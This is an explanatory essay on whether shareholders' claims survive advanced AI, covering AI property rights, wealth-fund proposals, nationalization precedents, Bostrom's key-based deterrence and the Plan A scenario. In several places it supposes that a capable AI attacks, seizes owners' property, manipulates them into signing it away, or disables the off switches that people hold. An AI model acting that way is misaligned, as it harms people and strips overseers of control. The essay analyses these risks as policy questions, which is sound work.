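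Enforceable contracts let the two sides trade instead of attacking each other. If every small deal is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack.

The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation does not account for impatience. With one deal a day, an AI would prefer to attack if it valued a gain a year from now at less than about 80 percent of the same gain today. An AI making many deals a day would have to be far more impatient to prefer attacking.

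Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, some returns would go to AI systems instead of shareholders by design. An AI might invent a vaccine in exchange for computing power to use as it likes, then do more work for more computing power. This could still be a good bargain for shareholders. Suppose an owner faces a 20 percent chance of losing everything to a hostile AI. If paying AI systems costs her a tenth of her wealth, she comes out ahead on average as long as it cuts that risk to below about 11 percent.

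One worry is that AI's share would grow beyond a tenth. A reader in *AI rights for human safety*, an online discussion of the proposal, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Salib and Goldstein expect people to have something to sell for longer than many assume. Even if AI becomes better at every task, its time may be so valuable that it still makes economic sense to leave some work to people. This is a reason to expect trade to continue, but people might still earn little or lose their share of the world's capital. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, which opposes the state bans as premature, acknowledges that personhood could let AI legally accumulate resources and concentrate power.

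*The case for AI property rights* proposes that AI systems earn wages, and that the companies that built them would have to persuade them to pay back the cost of training and running them. Only an AI that shared its maker's aims would do so voluntarily, so companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve alignment. This argument does not depend on AI wanting to buy human labor. But shareholders would lose their claim to the profit. If an AI earns $100 and costs $30 to train and run, its owner now keeps $70. Under the proposal, the AI could repay the $30 and keep the $70, and the owner would get more only if the AI chose to give it.

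Dwarkesh Patel, who also wants AI systems to have a stake in the existing order, would have governments tax those systems. He compares people to retirees, who receive roughly a fifth of a well-paid American worker's income. Workers pay because obeying the law is easier than the alternatives, not because they love retirees. People would then depend less on their shares and more on their influence over the government that collects the tax. One critic answered that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely, if ever, kept their political power.

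## Will governments and AI systems keep honouring shareholders' claims?

Shares depend on political power too, because somebody has to enforce shareholders' claims. If a company declares a dividend and doesn't pay it, a shareholder can sue, and officials can take the money from the company's bank account. This works only while the government is willing and able to make the company obey. A very capable AI might ignore the courts, and a government that could still control the company might take the shares for itself.

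### Whether AI would respect a share register

The writer who started the 2026 online discussion about buying galaxies with AI shares considers property even more fragile than human survival. Ownership is an entry in a database, and it has always needed armed power to enforce it. A superintelligent AI would be stronger than that power, so shares would buy little whether or not it cared about people. If it didn't, it could take what people own, as the Spanish took the Aztecs' gold, or talk them into signing it away. If it did, it might see no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it arrived.

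Scott Alexander agreed that nobody would get anything from a misaligned AI, but he disputed the claim about a well-meaning one. Developers aren't trying to build an AI that pursues the general good, and they have no commercial reason to start. They train AI to follow a specification that requires it to respect the law and its developer's rules. An AI like that would leave existing property rights in place. Political and business leaders would also have little time to invent a new economic order during the transition, and many of them are rich, which gives them a reason to keep the existing one.

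The first writer replied that developers wrote these specifications for chatbots. The specifications mostly cover which requests a model should refuse, and a model trained on them may behave differently in situations that its training did not cover. OpenAI's specification also tells its models not to act as enforcers of the law. An AI that followed this specification would not steal a saver's shares, but it would not stop anyone else from taking them.

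Alexander's reply is convincing for the law-abiding AI he describes, but shareholders would still depend on whoever makes the law. If a legislature cancels a class of shares, such an AI will treat them as canceled.

### Why powerful owners might protect one another

Property could also survive because powerful parties fear each other. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) describes how this already works for taxes. If one rich citizen cheats, the others' taxes fund the legal system that makes him pay. Each of the others keeps paying because the rest would punish anyone who stopped.

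Suppose ten owners each hold 10 units of wealth. If nine of them seize the tenth's holding and share it equally, each gains 1.11 units and then has 11.11 to lose. Ignoring possible gains from later seizures, each of the nine would have done better to leave the tenth alone if the seizure creates more than a 10 percent chance that they will lose their own holding next.

If a million small savers also hold 10 between them, the ten owners could take these savings and gain 1 each. The seizure would not endanger any of the ten if everyone understood that only small holders were at risk. The owners' fear of being next therefore protects a small saver only if the powerful can't easily separate her shares from theirs. She has some protection in an index fund that also holds politicians' pensions, but less in a company whose founders own a different class of stock from the public, because a law could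 cancel or dilute the public's class alone.

A saver could also lose her shares without any change in the law. Most savers hold their shares as entries in a broker's records and prove who they are with passwords, phone calls and scanned documents, which AI could steal or forge. An ordinary saver might then be unable to prove that an account was hers, even if large institutions still kept reliable records of their dealings with one another. This is more a reason for brokers to improve their identity checks than a reason to expect savers to lose everything.

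### What a government needs from its people

Democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and Ho suggest that this was partly because elites needed skilled workers, and literate urban workers could organize strikes more easily. If AI did all the work, people could no longer put pressure on elites by striking.

Small shareholders could also suffer from this change. Suppose an AI-run company earns 100, pays 20 in tax and leaves 80 for its owners, half for the founders and half for the public. The founders offer to pay 40 in tax instead of 20 if the government lets them cancel the public's shares. The government gains 20, the founders' income rises from 40 to 60, and the public loses 40. A government that relies on the public's work, taxes and votes has strong reasons to refuse, but it would have fewer if it relied only on a few AI companies for its revenue.

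Trammell and Ho also think this view may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to people whose labor it doesn't consider very valuable, especially the elderly. This is good evidence that a society can support people it doesn't need, but the two situations are only partly comparable. Workers who pay for other people's pensions today expect to draw their own later, while the owners of a fully automated economy would not expect to need one.

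### When voters want the shares

For now, owners have more reason to worry that the public will claim a stake in their companies. Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill for a national AI wealth fund would require the largest American AI companies to pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock. The tax would apply to companies with over $200 million in annual sales, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Newsday (2026) reports that it would also apply to new companies once they reached that threshold. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

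In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders also calls for equal public representation on company boards. Americans would therefore receive income from the companies but have a say in them only through officials.

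Existing shareholders would keep half of their company, but some might gain influence. Suppose a founder has 60 percent of the votes and other investors have 40. If the fund's new shares carried half of all votes, the founder would drop to 30 percent and the others to 20. The other investors, who can't outvote the founder now, could then do so by voting with the fund.

According to CPA Practice Advisor in June, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But public ownership has supporters in both parties and in the industry. President Trump was open to partial government ownership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI*), and the government has already acquired roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel (Santens, *How do we pay for universal basic income*).

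OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US public funds (Moon 2026, Engadget). Owners would come out ahead on average if giving up 5 percent removed a more than 10 percent risk of losing half their equity.

A government could also take the money gradually. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) assess taxes on robots and computing power, and public wealth funds. In a simple model of an economy whose growth would otherwise bypass people, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4 percent. Paying 4 percent of their holdings every year would leave human shareholders after 17 years with half of what they would have had without the tax, even though the rate sounds much milder than Sanders's tax.

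### What happened to shareholders in 2008

Shareholders may get little when a government seizes their company, even where courts are independent. Britain nationalized the mortgage bank Northern Rock in February 2008, during the financial crisis, after a run on its deposits. The law promised compensation but required the valuer to assume that the government had withdrawn its support. On that assumption he found the shares worthless, and the shareholders received nothing. They challenged the terms in British courts and at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost.

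In September 2008 the United States took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without canceling their shares. A federal regulator took over the powers of the directors and shareholders, and the Treasury supplied money in exchange for a new class of stock. In 2012 the regulator and the Treasury changed the terms so that the Treasury received nearly all future profits. People could still buy and sell the old shares, but those shares carried no effective vote and little prospect of a dividend. The Supreme Court rejected the shareholders' main claim in 2021. In 2023 a jury awarded some of them $612 million because the 2012 change had broken an implied promise of fair dealing.

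Both governments were rescuing companies in serious trouble, so the danger to a profitable AI developer is probably smaller than these cases suggest. The valuation rule for Northern Rock is still a useful warning, because an AI company may depend on government permits for its data centers and its most capable models. If a future law required the valuer to assume that the company had no permits, full compensation could again be close to zero.

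### Making seizure expensive in advance

Nick Bostrom's plan for open global investment is meant to deter governments from seizing AI companies. Defense contractors protect themselves partly by putting factories in key political districts. AI companies can't easily do the same, because they employ few people and the public may blame them for lost jobs. Bostrom therefore wants political and economic elites in many countries to own shares in AI companies, so that powerful people lose money if a government seizes one. Foreigners could buy shares, with a limit of perhaps 20 percent for any one country.

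The company would also keep some data centers and software abroad, and the US government would promise not to nationalize it, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also considers giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the company's US data centers would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signed messages. If nine countries held keys and the data centers needed messages from at least four, any six countries could shut the data centers down after a seizure by withholding theirs. The keys would protect shareholders only if the governments holding them chose to act on the shareholders' behalf.

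Under the plan, investors would receive both profits and votes. Bostrom wants to spread both widely, but his example has three classes of shares, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If these classes made up 80, 19 and 1 percent of the shares, the highest class would have 79 percent of the votes and the lowest about 6 percent. He suggests that anyone in the world might buy the lowest class, while founders and other key parties could receive the highest, so most investors would have an income but almost no say in decisions.

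He argues that this would still be fairer to the world than a project owned only by Americans. He puts the Gini coefficient of global stock ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans, which would exclude about 96 percent of humanity. But both figures are extremely high, and the first measures who owns stocks, not who would control the company under his share classes.

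Bostrom concedes that AI companies may be easier targets than defense contractors. He thinks that if AI advances quickly, the company may have to work unusually closely with the government, and shareholders would then need additional safeguards. He intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence. It makes seizure by a cautious government less likely, but offers little protection against a government willing to accept the consequences or an AI that can disable the switches.

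### Cash, shares or an off switch

Bostrom would let people buy a stake. Trammell and Ho ask what the government should give to people who can't afford one, and they rank the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital:

| Scheme | What people receive | Their say over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners of robots | None |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the government | Only as voters, through taxes and regulation |
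| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares the government owns | Through the government, which votes the shares |
| Universal basic capital | Their own shares and the dividends | Direct, if the shares carry votes |
| Universal basic capital with off switches | Their own equipment as well | They can also shut the equipment down |

Shares have an advantage over a tax-funded income, because shareholders still receive dividends wherever the company moves. It is less clear whether shares also give citizens more control. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of separate shareholdings. This is plausible, because only a little over 2 percent of eligible investors have used Vanguard's voting program.

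People who could no longer strike could use the off switches to stop part of the machinery instead. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and that destroying critical infrastructure would carry immense risks, but they use the idea to illustrate what really secure control would require. A shareholder with such a switch would not have to wait for a court, but she would need to know when to use it and keep the company's AI from disabling it.

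The government could give people cash to buy their own shares, so it is not obvious that it should give them shares directly. Trammell and Ho offer three possible reasons. People given cash might save too little, because they are used to earning a living and trusting the state. Widespread ownership might also protect everybody, including those who would not have bought shares themselves, from a few very rich people. A large public fund might invest in private companies that turn small savers away.

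Trammell and Ho leave aside how a government would raise the money. Existing shareholders would probably supply much of it, but they might still prefer a generous scheme to a meager one if it made voters less likely to seize the rest of their wealth.

### Who owns the economy in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with a more hopeful scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which its announcement calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to monitor each other's data centers and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that existing companies would continue to train AI and use it for business. Private shareholders would therefore still own the developers.

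Their shares might earn much less than the growth of the economy suggests. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Luisa Rodriguez that many companies in several countries would sell equivalent AI (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Governments would also limit growth to one doubling a year through tradable permits for computing power. Suppose a new block of chips would bring in 100 a year and cost 40, including a normal return for investors. If the government auctioned the permit, competing companies would bid nearly 60 for it, and shareholders would keep little beyond the normal return.

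Permit fees would pay for a "citizens' dividend". In Alexander's account, it rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* quotes the plan as starting at $45,000 in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035. Either 2035 amount would make people rich, but despite the name, recipients would hold no shares. Only 8 percent of Americans would still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, so most would depend on a payment they could influence only as voters. Adults outside the United States and China would get about $10,000 by 2035, and they have no vote in American elections.

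The plan also deliberately puts some private property at risk. If the agreement collapsed, Kokotajlo would want to destroy the data centers built since it began, so that neither side could use them to race. Shareholders would bear that loss unless governments compensated them. Under the plan, people give AI final control over matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, once they are very certain that it is aligned, while human leaders still decide policy. From then on, property would depend on AI as well as on the law, though people would have spent about a decade learning how to make it trustworthy.

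One reader of the announcement objected that a government worried enough to make this deal would take over the AI companies instead. The Defense Production Act could provide the legal authority, and a candidate who promised a takeover might beat one with a more complicated plan. The same objection applies to Bostrom's model. The 2026 proposals give the objection some support, although both Sanders and Altman would leave at least half of each company privately owned.

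Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees a roughly 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that would make share ownership irrelevant.
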